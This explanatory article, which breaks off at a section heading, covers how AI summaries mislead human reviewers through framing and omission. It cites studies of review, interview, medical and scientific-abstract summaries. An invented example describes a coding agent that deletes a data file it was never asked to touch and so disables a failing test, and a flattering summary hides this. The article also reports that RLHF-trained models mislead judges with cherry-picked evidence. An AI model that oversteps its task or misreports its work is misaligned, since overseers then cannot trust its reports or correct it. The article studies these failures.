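# Framing and omission in AI summaries given to human reviewers

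## How a summary can mislead without a false sentence

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a long text in seconds. Organisations use these summaries where people have to judge more text than they can read, whether that is one very long document or thousands of short ones. A doctor taking over a patient may face hundreds of pages of notes. An engineer may have the records of dozens of overnight runs by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a file editor or a browser. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) reports that health systems increasingly have LLMs draft summaries of patients' records, and in evaluations of those drafts the most common failure is leaving out clinically important information.

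The *source* is the full document, transcript or log that the model summarizes. The *reviewer* is the person who must judge the source, whether to approve, reject, rate or escalate it or to decide a case. An *omission* is a detail in the source that bears on this judgment and is missing from the summary. Every summary leaves things out, so what counts as an omission depends on the reviewer's decision. For example, a patient's penicillin allergy matters to a prescriber but hardly at all to a billing clerk.

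*Framing* is the choice of emphasis, order and wording that makes the same facts look better, worse or more certain. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) give two summaries of one BBC article as examples in *Frame In, Frame Out*, a study of AI-written news summaries. The human-written summary states that, according to a study, shops in South Africa have sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". The same facts can support both versions. Pastorino and Moosavi count omission as part of framing, as media scholars usually do, but it helps to separate the two because a reader can see a summary's wording but not what it leaves out. When framing changes the overall tone, researchers can measure this by counting how often a positive source gets a neutral summary or a neutral source gets a negative one.

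*Position bias* is a tendency to reflect some parts of the source, often the beginning, more than others. A *tilt* is an average shift in one direction across many summaries, too small to notice in any one of them. For example, a model might describe the same work history slightly less warmly whenever the applicant is over fifty. Each summary would pass inspection, and reviewers could detect the difference only by comparing many matched cases.

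All of these differ from factual errors, which are statements that the source contradicts or does not support, such as a wrong dose or an invented date. A reviewer who doubts such a statement can check it against the source.

### Two true summaries of one log

In an invented case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a payroll program that miscounts the days in leap years. The surrounding software logs everything the agent does, 60 steps in all. At step 18 the agent corrects the faulty calculation. At step 22 it runs the program's 148 automatic tests; 147 pass and one, a test of overtime pay, fails. At step 29 it runs the overtime test on the original code, where it also fails, so the repair did not cause the failure. At step 41 the agent deletes a file of 2019 pay rates that the overtime test needs. Nobody had asked it to touch the file, though the company's version history still holds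 a copy. The agent then writes three new tests for leap years. In the final run 150 tests pass, none fail, and the test software skips the overtime test because its data file is gone.

One summary of this log might read:

> The agent found and fixed the bug in the leap-year calculation. It wrote three new tests for the fix, and all three pass. In the final run of the test suite, 150 tests passed and none failed. The agent also removed an old data file.

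Another might read:

> The agent deleted a payroll data file that nobody had asked it to touch. A test of overtime pay, which had failed after the agent changed the code, needs that file and no longer runs. The agent also edited the leap-year calculation.

Every sentence in both summaries is true. A reviewer would probably approve the work after reading only the first and reject it after reading only the second. Someone who had read the log would more likely keep the repair, restore the file and ask a colleague to look at the overtime test, which was broken before the agent started.

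Most of the gap between the two summaries comes from selection. The first omits the failed test and the link between that test and the deleted file. The second omits step 29, the surviving copy and the three new tests. Order adds to the gap, because the repair opens one summary and closes the other, where it reads as an afterthought. The rest comes from wording. "Removed an old data file" and "deleted a payroll data file that nobody had asked it to touch" describe the same act. The word "after" in the second summary gives the correct order of events, but most readers will take it to mean that one caused the other.

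### How readers respond to framing and to missing facts

The standard evidence that wording alone can change a decision is Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A, the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while under Program D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose Program C, the certain option.

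Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as 400 dying, and the gamble has the same expected result in either version. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the reference point people use to judge outcomes. People tend to take a sure gain over a gamble but to gamble to avoid a sure loss, and they see the outcomes as gains when the wording is "saved" and as losses when it is "die".

Reviewers more often rate a thing by its described qualities than choose between gambles, so research on *attribute framing*, in which one quality gets a positive or a negative label, is more relevant to them. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) had consumers rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The "lean" label drew more favourable ratings. The effect shrank when people tasted the meat, which Levin and Gaeth took to mean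 that informative experience of a product weakens the label's influence. By analogy, a reviewer who opens the source should depend less on the summary's wording than one who never does, though rating beef is quite different from reviewing a case file.

The effect also appears with ordinary prose. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025) recast 1,000 real statements with a clear sentiment, each in a positive or a negative light, and asked people and eleven language models to judge the sentiment. The models' responses correlated with the human ones (0.52 or higher), and positive recasting moved both more than negative recasting did. A second model checking a summary's tone may therefore be swayed by the same framing as the human reader.

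Omission affects readers differently, because there is nothing on the page to react to. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and asked whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and only one side's three arguments. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was about 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging and about 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments against.

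People with half the facts rated their information as adequate as the control group rated its own, and they were somewhat more confident in their recommendation (0.71 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some then read the missing half, and roughly two thirds of those kept their first recommendation. The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the school, and a trained reviewer may be warier. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that a reviewer will notice a gap without help.

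### Why faithfulness checks miss omissions

The usual automatic safeguard is a *faithfulness* check. Software splits the summary into sentences or smaller claims and tests whether the source supports each one. The score is, in effect, the fraction of the summary's claims that the source supports. Both payroll summaries would score 100%, as would a summary that said only "The agent edited the leap-year calculation."

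The failed test at step 22 cannot lower the first summary's score, because no sentence in that summary mentions it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) make this point in *COVERAGE-TRACE* about established measures such as FactCC, QAFactEval and AlignScore, which have no text to verify when a fact is missing. Finding omissions requires checking the source against the summary and measuring what share of the decision-relevant facts in the source the summary includes, so someone must first list those facts. Lin's approach for hospital records is to train a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs came into wide use, so that it learns which sentences in the notes clinicians tend to carry over. When an AI summary leaves out sentences of that kind, they are treated as candidate omissions.

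A second model given both the summary and its source may still fail to notice that something important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of notes of medical consultations. The notes in each pair were identical except for one flaw. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered. Eight versions of an AI judge scored the notes against the transcript. The measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, with 0.5 equal to chance. The eight versions reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

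The simplest judge, which answered yes or no on faithfulness alone, scored 0.50 on omissions, as expected of a check that doesn't look for missing information. Telling yes-or-no judges to look for it as well mainly made them flag more notes overall, including 40 to 42% of those with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still missed most omissions, catching 36.9% of them, and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues ran the eight judges without extended reasoning to match the budgets of deployed checkers.

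The weakness also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with some lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and false reports. When Fu and colleagues instead asked models to find unrelated lines inserted into poems, all three models they tried scored close to 99.5%. They suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which picks out relevant pieces of text and has nothing to pick out where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which is consistent with that explanation, but a summary doesn't mark what it leaves out.

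Human checkers may not share this blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as outright errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

### Why language models distort when they summarise

The simplest proposed cause is the length limit, which forces a summary to leave out some facts, and the omissions are not random. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) measured this on the management commentary in companies' quarterly reports, sorting facts into headline results, context (caveats, comparisons, offsetting items) and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the source but 9% of the summary. Transcripts of earnings calls are shorter, so more facts fit into the same space and most of the context survived. The loss of caveats under a tight limit has therefore been measured,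 at least for financial text. However, a model made the investment decisions in that study, so it did not measure the effect on human investors.

Compression can also remove individual phrases that express doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which examined Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries contained fewer conversational hedges, the spoken equivalents of "I think" or "sort of". Formal expressions of uncertainty became more frequent, but not enough to make up for the loss.

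Studies have also measured position bias directly. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were less faithful to the middle of long documents than to their beginnings and ends. *ARC* (2025) found a similar pattern in summaries of long legal cases, where arguments near the beginning and end were more likely to survive. Human summaries of the same cases did not show this pattern, so the location of the important arguments does not fully explain it. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a finding by Olabisi and Agrawal that, when tweets were sorted by dialect, summaries could favour whichever group came first.

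The problem may have largely disappeared in newer models, though the best evidence comes from a different task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and moved that document around. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 percentage points with the position, compared with 6.8 for a very small model. The result may not carry over to summarising, because a summariser has to decide what matters without a question to guide it.

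The third explanation is training. Developers commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like confident, agreeable or tidy text for its own sake, training will push towards it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition under which this happens for agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Optimisation initially makes such agreement more frequent where agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than the rest. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, to varying degrees.

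Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human judges. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the output within a time limit of three to ten minutes. After RLHF, people approved the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but its correctness barely improved. In the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. Some of the trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked evidence, the same kind of selection as in the payroll example.

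None of these three studies of training measured summaries, so it is only a conjecture that training on human ratings makes summaries more positive or more certain than their sources. The conjecture is reasonable, because a rater who has not read the source can judge how clear and confident a summary sounds but cannot mark it down for a missing caveat.

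## Product reviews and interviews: changes of tone and what readers chose

Product reviews are convenient for studying framing because they express a clear opinion and their readers have a simple decision to make. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI summaries change the tone of their sources and how that change affects decisions to buy. They had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. On average across the models and both kinds of text, 26.42% of the summaries had a different tone from their source, and 10.12% resembled the beginning of the source markedly more than its middle.

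### How the two measures work

To measure tone, Alessa and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is the share of pairs in which the two labels differ:

$$\text{framing-change rate} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } f_i \neq g_i}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $f_i$ is the label of source $i$, and $g_i$ is the label of its summary. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries had a different label from the source for 160 of the 1,000 product reviews, a rate of 16.0%.

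The rate depends on how well GPT-4o-mini recognises tone. In their published reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported testing it by having it guess the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews from the text. With the stars grouped into negative, neutral and positive, it matched the customers' ratings 92% of the time. Each pair of review and summary gives it two chances to be wrong, so if its errors on the two were independent, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even when the summary had kept the tone. Two of the six models had rates no higher than that on product reviews. The errors are probably not independent, since a review that confuses the classifier is likely to produce a summary that confuses it in the same way. The true amount of noise should therefore be smaller, but some of the measured change is probably noise.

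Mixed reviews are another difficulty, because the classifier has to give each one a single label. The first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (July 2025), includes a customer's review of a Samsung tablet. The customer calls it fun and useful for the price and praises its apps and looks, but complains about the storage and battery and ends by returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary keeps one clause of praise, lists the faults and mentions the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counts as a change of framing. A shopper who wanted to know the customer's verdict might still find the summary fair.

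One peer reviewer asked how often human summarisers would change the tone of the same texts. Alessa and colleagues said they did not know, but that humans could not do this work at the scale at which companies use LLMs. That answer is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on AI summaries, because how often the models change the tone matters to them whatever a human would have done. It leaves open whether the models are unusual in this, or whether anyone who shortens a mixed review will sometimes make it sound more positive or more negative.

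For position bias, the researchers cut each source into three equal parts and compared the summary with each part. They used an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The position-bias score, which Alessa and colleagues call the primacy bias score, is the share of summaries whose similarity to the first third, $s_b$, exceeds their similarity to the middle third, $s_m$, by more than a margin $\alpha$ of 0.05:

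$$\text{position-bias score} = \frac{\text{number of summaries with } s_b - s_m > \alpha}{n}$$

A summary with a similarity of 0.88 to the beginning and 0.82 to the middle would count, but one with 0.86 and 0.82 would fall short of the 0.05 margin, which Alessa and colleagues described as a simple rule of thumb. The score does not use the last third of the source.

For every model and both kinds of text, the average summary matched the beginning of the text more closely than the middle. The gaps were mostly small, such as 0.848 against 0.826 for GPT-3.5-turbo on product reviews, but significance tests on five of the models ruled out chance. A closer match to the beginning may not be a fault, because customers often open with their overall opinion, and interviewers usually open by introducing the guest and the topic, which a good summary should include. Alessa and colleagues argued that all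 parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who weighed the peer reviews for the conference, disagreed, arguing that summarising would then have no point.

### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between the six models:

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Position-bias score, reviews | Position-bias score, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
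| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The July 2025 version covered only GPT-3.5-turbo, the two Llama models and Phi-3-mini, so its averages were lower, at 21.86% for tone and 5.94% for position. Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B after a peer reviewer asked why they had left out the Qwen and Gemma families. Both 2025 models are newer than the other four, yet they changed the tone of interviews far more often and had much higher position-bias scores.

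None of the six models was among the strongest when the study appeared in December 2025. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, and most of the others are small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The results therefore don't give a rate for the large models that companies use in 2026. That rate would not necessarily be lower, since within this study the newer models did worse, and so did the largest open model on most measures.

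The choice of reviews may also have affected the results. The July 2025 version describes a random sample of Amazon's electronics reviews, but the reply to peer reviewers describes the 1,000 longest that fitted the models' input limit. These averaged 2,180 tokens, or a little over 1,500 words. Alessa and colleagues explained that position bias tends to be stronger in longer texts. If they did use the longest reviews, the rates may not apply to most customer reviews, which are only a few sentences long.

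### Which way the tone moved

The framing-change rate counts shifts in both directions, so a high rate does not by itself show that summaries lean positive or negative. The July 2025 tables break the shifts down for the four older models. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. It affected 6.2 to 7.4% of the summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models, and 21.2% of those by Phi-3-mini. Changes from negative to neutral came next, at 2.8 to 6.9%. Between 1.4 and 2.2% of summaries presented a negative review as positive. These percentages are shares of all reviews, so the rates among negative reviews alone must be higher.

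Three of the four models made roughly as many product reviews more negative as more positive. GPT-3.5-turbo made 8.1% more negative and 7.9% more positive. Phi-3-mini tilted clearly against the products, making 23.8% of the reviews more negative and 10.7% more positive. The ScienceBlog article *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reported instead that the models tend to lean positive. It described the tablet summary as presenting the faults as minor drawbacks, but the study had counted that summary as more negative than the review.

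In the interviews, 8.9 to 13.1% of summaries turned a negative source neutral, while 7.3 to 8.6% turned a neutral source negative. All four models made more interviews sound better than worse, by 1.3 to 6.6 percentage points. This is closer to the kind of tilt that matters to a reviewer, but the result depends on the same classifier. A classifier that tends to label short, dry text as neutral would produce some of this pattern by itself, because it would label summaries of both negative interviews and positive reviews as neutral.

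### What readers chose

Peer reviewers objected that Alessa and colleagues had only assumed, in the July 2025 version, that a change of tone affects people's decisions. The researchers then ran an experiment with 70 people, using products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to UC San Diego's article on the work, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read AI summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The summaries also raised the price participants were willing to pay by 4.5%.

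According to the published abstract, people were 32% more likely to buy, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 52%. In relative terms, the summaries made a decision to buy about 60% more likely.

The experiment shows how a bad summary can affect buying, but the 84% does not describe a typical summary. The researchers chose neutral or negative reviews that a model had wrongly summarised as positive, and looked for extreme changes among them. In the July 2025 tables, about 4% of each model's product summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Even if every one of these raised buying by the full 32 points, the average effect across all reviews would be little more than one point. The more common change, from positive to neutral, presumably puts some buyers off, which would reduce the average further. The two headline figures therefore cannot be combined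 to conclude that a quarter of summaries shift buying by 32 points.

Part of the gap may also have causes other than tone. The summaries were shorter than the original reviews and probably tidier, and people may be more willing to buy a product after reading something clear. Including a group that read summaries with the original tone would have separated these explanations. Research on attribute framing gives some reason to think that tone accounts for much of the gap.

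UC San Diego and ScienceBlog describe the procedure differently, which affects what the 52% means. According to UC San Diego, people said whether they would buy a product. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and had them choose between two manufacturers of each product. If so, 52% would be close to chance, and the 84% would measure preference over a rival rather than willingness to buy.

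The statistics leave little doubt that the summaries had an effect, though they probably overstate the certainty. Alessa and colleagues reported a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference between the two shares. In a comparison of this kind, the value cannot exceed the number of decisions, so the 70 people must have made more than one each. The test treats all decisions as independent, but someone who says yes to one product may be more likely to say yes to the next. A gap this wide would probably still be statistically significant under a stricter test, and the analysis of prices used a model that can account for repeated answers from one person.

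Abeer Alessa, the lead author, told Live Science (*Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*) that shifts in framing could also affect how people see a patient or a school applicant whose documents an AI has summarised. The experiment can't show how large that effect would be. Doctors and admissions officers have more reason than headlamp buyers to check the source, but they often have far more to read.

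Evidence from actual sales is consistent with this, but leaves more room for other explanations. *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?* (2025) followed 3,781 Amazon products between February 2023 and February 2024, while Amazon was introducing AI summaries of reviews, and found that the summaries were associated with more purchases. A favourable tone could explain this, but so could the time a summary saves shoppers who would otherwise have given up on a long page of reviews.

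Changes of tone do not sway readers in every setting. Sensify Lab (2026), a research group at the University of Delaware, tested news articles that AI had rewritten with a different sentiment or framing. Readers' perceptions were surprisingly stable, though extreme sentiment made the articles seem more biased and strengthened readers' negative emotions. Judging a news article differs from choosing a product, and readers who already know something about a story have more to weigh against its tone than shoppers who know only what a summary says.

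### Attempts to preserve the tone

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods of reducing the models' errors. Some targeted framing, others position bias, and others false answers about recent news. UC San Diego reports that none worked in all cases. The results for Llama-3-8B on product reviews illustrate this. Without any of these methods, the model had a framing-change rate of 14.5% and a position-bias score of 7.0%.

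The most effective method against changes of framing was *weighted token decoding*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token before one is selected. The method lowers the scores of tokens with negative associations. In the July 2025 results, it reduced the framing-change rate from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference that could be chance. The position-bias score rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

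Making negative words less likely can correct summaries that are harsher than their reviews, which was the most common error with product reviews. But even if the gain is real, the method also makes negative words less likely when they are accurate, as when a customer reports that a charger caught fire. A developer who applied it everywhere could lower the overall rate of framing changes while shifting the remaining errors towards favourable framing, which the experiment found to increase buying.

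*Weighted summaries* target position bias instead. The software splits the review into three parts, has the model summarise each in about a third of the total length, and joins the results. Average similarity between summary and source rose from 0.843 to 0.910, so the summaries apparently covered more of the review. But the framing-change rate rose slightly, to 15.1%, and the position-bias score more than doubled, also to 15.1%.

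Oddly, the method that gives each third of the review the same space made the score for position bias worse. This may be because customers tend to state their main opinion at the start and return to it later, so a summary of any part resembles the beginning. If so, the score partly reflects how people write reviews, and a high score does not show that the model neglected the middle. The high scores of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B would also be less worrying, because their summaries, like the weighted ones, were highly similar to all three parts of the source.

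Other methods were no more reliable. Shuffling a review's sentences before summarising it raised the rate of framing changes to 21.2%, perhaps because a complaint that qualifies earlier praise means something different when it comes first. Instructing the model to be unbiased, omit nothing and preserve the sentiment reduced changes of tone in interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%, but the rate for product reviews rose to 15.2%.

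### Many reviews in one summary

Alessa and colleagues had models summarise one review at a time. Travel and shopping sites more often condense many reviews into one paragraph, so the model has to select which customers' experiences to mention. The British consumer organisation Which? investigated such summaries on Tripadvisor and found that they did not accurately reflect what travellers had written (Kate Pasola, *The hidden dangers behind Tripadvisor's AI hotel summaries*, *Which? Travel*, July/August 2026).

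One of its examples was the Occidental Caribe, a hotel in the Dominican Republic. A guest wrote that her room smelled of sewage and that half of her wedding party of 68 had fallen ill. Another, who visited in January, reported a smell of mould throughout the hotel. Several guests had no running water, and one showered with bottled water. Which? also found that broken toilets had dripped on guests in the rooms below. Tripadvisor's AI summary described the hotel's amenities as "abundant" and referred to "inconsistent" cleanliness and "maintenance issues".

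That summary would probably pass a faithfulness check, because broken toilets are a maintenance issue and a hotel where some rooms smell of sewage does have inconsistent cleanliness. But the same general terms also fit a hotel with dusty shelves and a slow lift, so a reader can't tell which kind of hotel this is. The summary also omits the illness in the wedding party.

The other example is more serious. Several guests who had stayed at the Kaia Coracesium on the Turkish coast the previous summer wrote that they felt unsafe because male staff had repeatedly sexually harassed them. Which? lists this among the dangers that Tripadvisor's summaries leave out. Someone choosing where to take a family would almost certainly want to know about it, so the omission is grave even if the rest of the summary is accurate.

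Which? looked for hotels where the summary and the reviews diverged, so its examples don't show how common such summaries are. They do suggest that a summary can omit serious complaints even when the model isn't biased toward pleasant wording, because a summary of many reviews normally reports what they have in common. If 200 guests mention the pool and four mention harassment, the summary will mention the pool but may leave out the harassment, which matters far more to someone deciding whether to book. The framing-change rate would not count this omission either if the summary and most of the reviews were positive.

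*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) uses the term "positivity bias" for AI summaries that soften consumers' negative feedback. A more neutral tone would have solved only part of the problem for the hotels. The Occidental Caribe summary needed plainer words for faults it already mentioned. For the Kaia Coracesium, the site would have had to look for reports of danger separately and show them even if only a few guests had made them.

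## Research papers: summaries that drop the limits of a finding

The result of a medical trial applies to the patients who took part, at the doses they took and over the weeks the trial lasted. A summary that leaves out those limits can claim more than the researchers did, even if it keeps the tone of the result. For example, in one trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week duration and the body mass index result, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the trial's concluding sentence.

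Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found this example while comparing 4,900 AI summaries with their sources. They call a summary an *overgeneralisation* if its conclusion is broader than the source's. They did not judge whether the broader conclusion was true.

### How the study counted overgeneralisations

Four older models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Six newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee added in March 2025, summarised only the medical abstracts. Some of the ten models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

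A conclusion could become broader in three ways. It could turn into a *generic*, a present-tense sentence about a whole category with no "some", "many" or percentage to limit it, such as "parental warmth is protective". It could move from the past tense, which describes what happened in one sample, to the present. Or a description could become a recommendation. These examples come from the study, shortened here:

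| Change | Original | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to generic | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations |
| Past to present | Drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats per day than avoiding caffeine | Drinking coffee "does not significantly increase" premature heartbeats |
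| Description to recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" in preventing further heart disease | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for patients with cardiovascular disease |

Two experts labelled each text "generalised" if its results included at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding claim, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them and largely agreed.

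In practice the label depends on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that went from restricted to generalised equals the number that went from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and prompt. So the dulaglutide summary, which lost four details, counts the same as one that only changed "did" to "does".

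Changing the tense slightly affects how people read a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales, and collected 100 sets of ratings from chatbots. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Across people and chatbots together, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely the finding applies, and very slightly higher on credibility.

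### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test every model with the added instruction.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
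| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper reports most of its comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Llama 3.3 wrote 89 generalised summaries and 11 restricted ones, so its odds of generalising were about 8 to 1. Of the original abstracts, 20% were generalised, so their odds were 1 to 4. The odds ratio is therefore about 32, or 39 in the regression, which adjusts for other differences between the tests. Llama's summaries were about four and a half times as likely to be generalised as the abstracts (89% against 20%), though Peters and Chin-Yee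 describe the result as "39 times" the likelihood. For all ten models together, the odds ratio was 2.

Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* wrongly reports that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is for Llama 3.3 when it was asked to be accurate, and it measures how far the share of generalised conclusions rose above the 20% in the original texts. Some of those broader conclusions may well be correct.

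The type of journal also matters, as nearly all the measured broadening comes from medical abstracts, where leading journals tend to report results in the past tense. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 already had a generalised conclusion (calculated by subtracting the medical abstracts from the full set of 200), so the models had little room to broaden them. With the plain request, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of those 100.

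Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models do worse, and that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The table supports the first claim fairly well, apart from ChatGPT-4.5. The claim about Claude needs more care, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 restricted abstracts and narrowed only 2 generalised ones, which would very rarely happen by chance. The result was not significant in the regression because the margin of error was wide. ChatGPT-4.5 had just one more generalised summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the paper lists it among the models that overgeneralise, although its p-value of 0.047 misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 they had set for that analysis. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but the share of generalised summaries rose with each Claude model they tested.

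### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries of the 100 full articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The AI summaries were, and their odds of containing one were 4.85 times those of the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This odds ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

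Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported the odds ratio of 4.85 as "five times more likely", and the paper's abstract uses nearly the same wording. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, for instance, that odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, a little under twice the share. The article also attributes the result to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, but the comparison with experts covered 600 AI summaries, none by Llama or Claude.

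*Journal Watch* is a demanding standard because specialists write it for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office has more reason to exaggerate and might do no better than the models.

Other human experts have done worse than a model on a different measure. *Large language model versus clinician written summaries of research papers* compared 24 expert-edited digests for family doctors with summaries by Microsoft Copilot, which ran a model of the same class as ChatGPT-4o. Nine of the experts' summaries and two of Copilot's contained errors, and the experts' versions often covered the limitations of the research poorly. The sample is small, and the prompt asked for a set format, which may have helped Copilot keep details it would have dropped with a plain request. The comparison didn't count tense or generics, so it doesn't contradict the finding about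 *Journal Watch*.

### Asking for accuracy and lowering the temperature

Adding the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90). For most models, the share of summaries with such a conclusion did not double. DeepSeek's share rose from 46% to 87%, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose by only six points on the medical abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%.

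Peters and Chin-Yee also tried telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, because an earlier study had found this wording improved accuracy on other tasks. The wording had no significant effect overall. DeepSeek's share rose to 68%, while Llama 3.3's fell to 76%.

A lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If 60% of a model's summaries were generalised at 0.7, about 26% would be generalised at 0. Many chatbots don't let users change the temperature, though, so the remedy mostly suits organisations that run a model through their own software.

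### Proposed explanations

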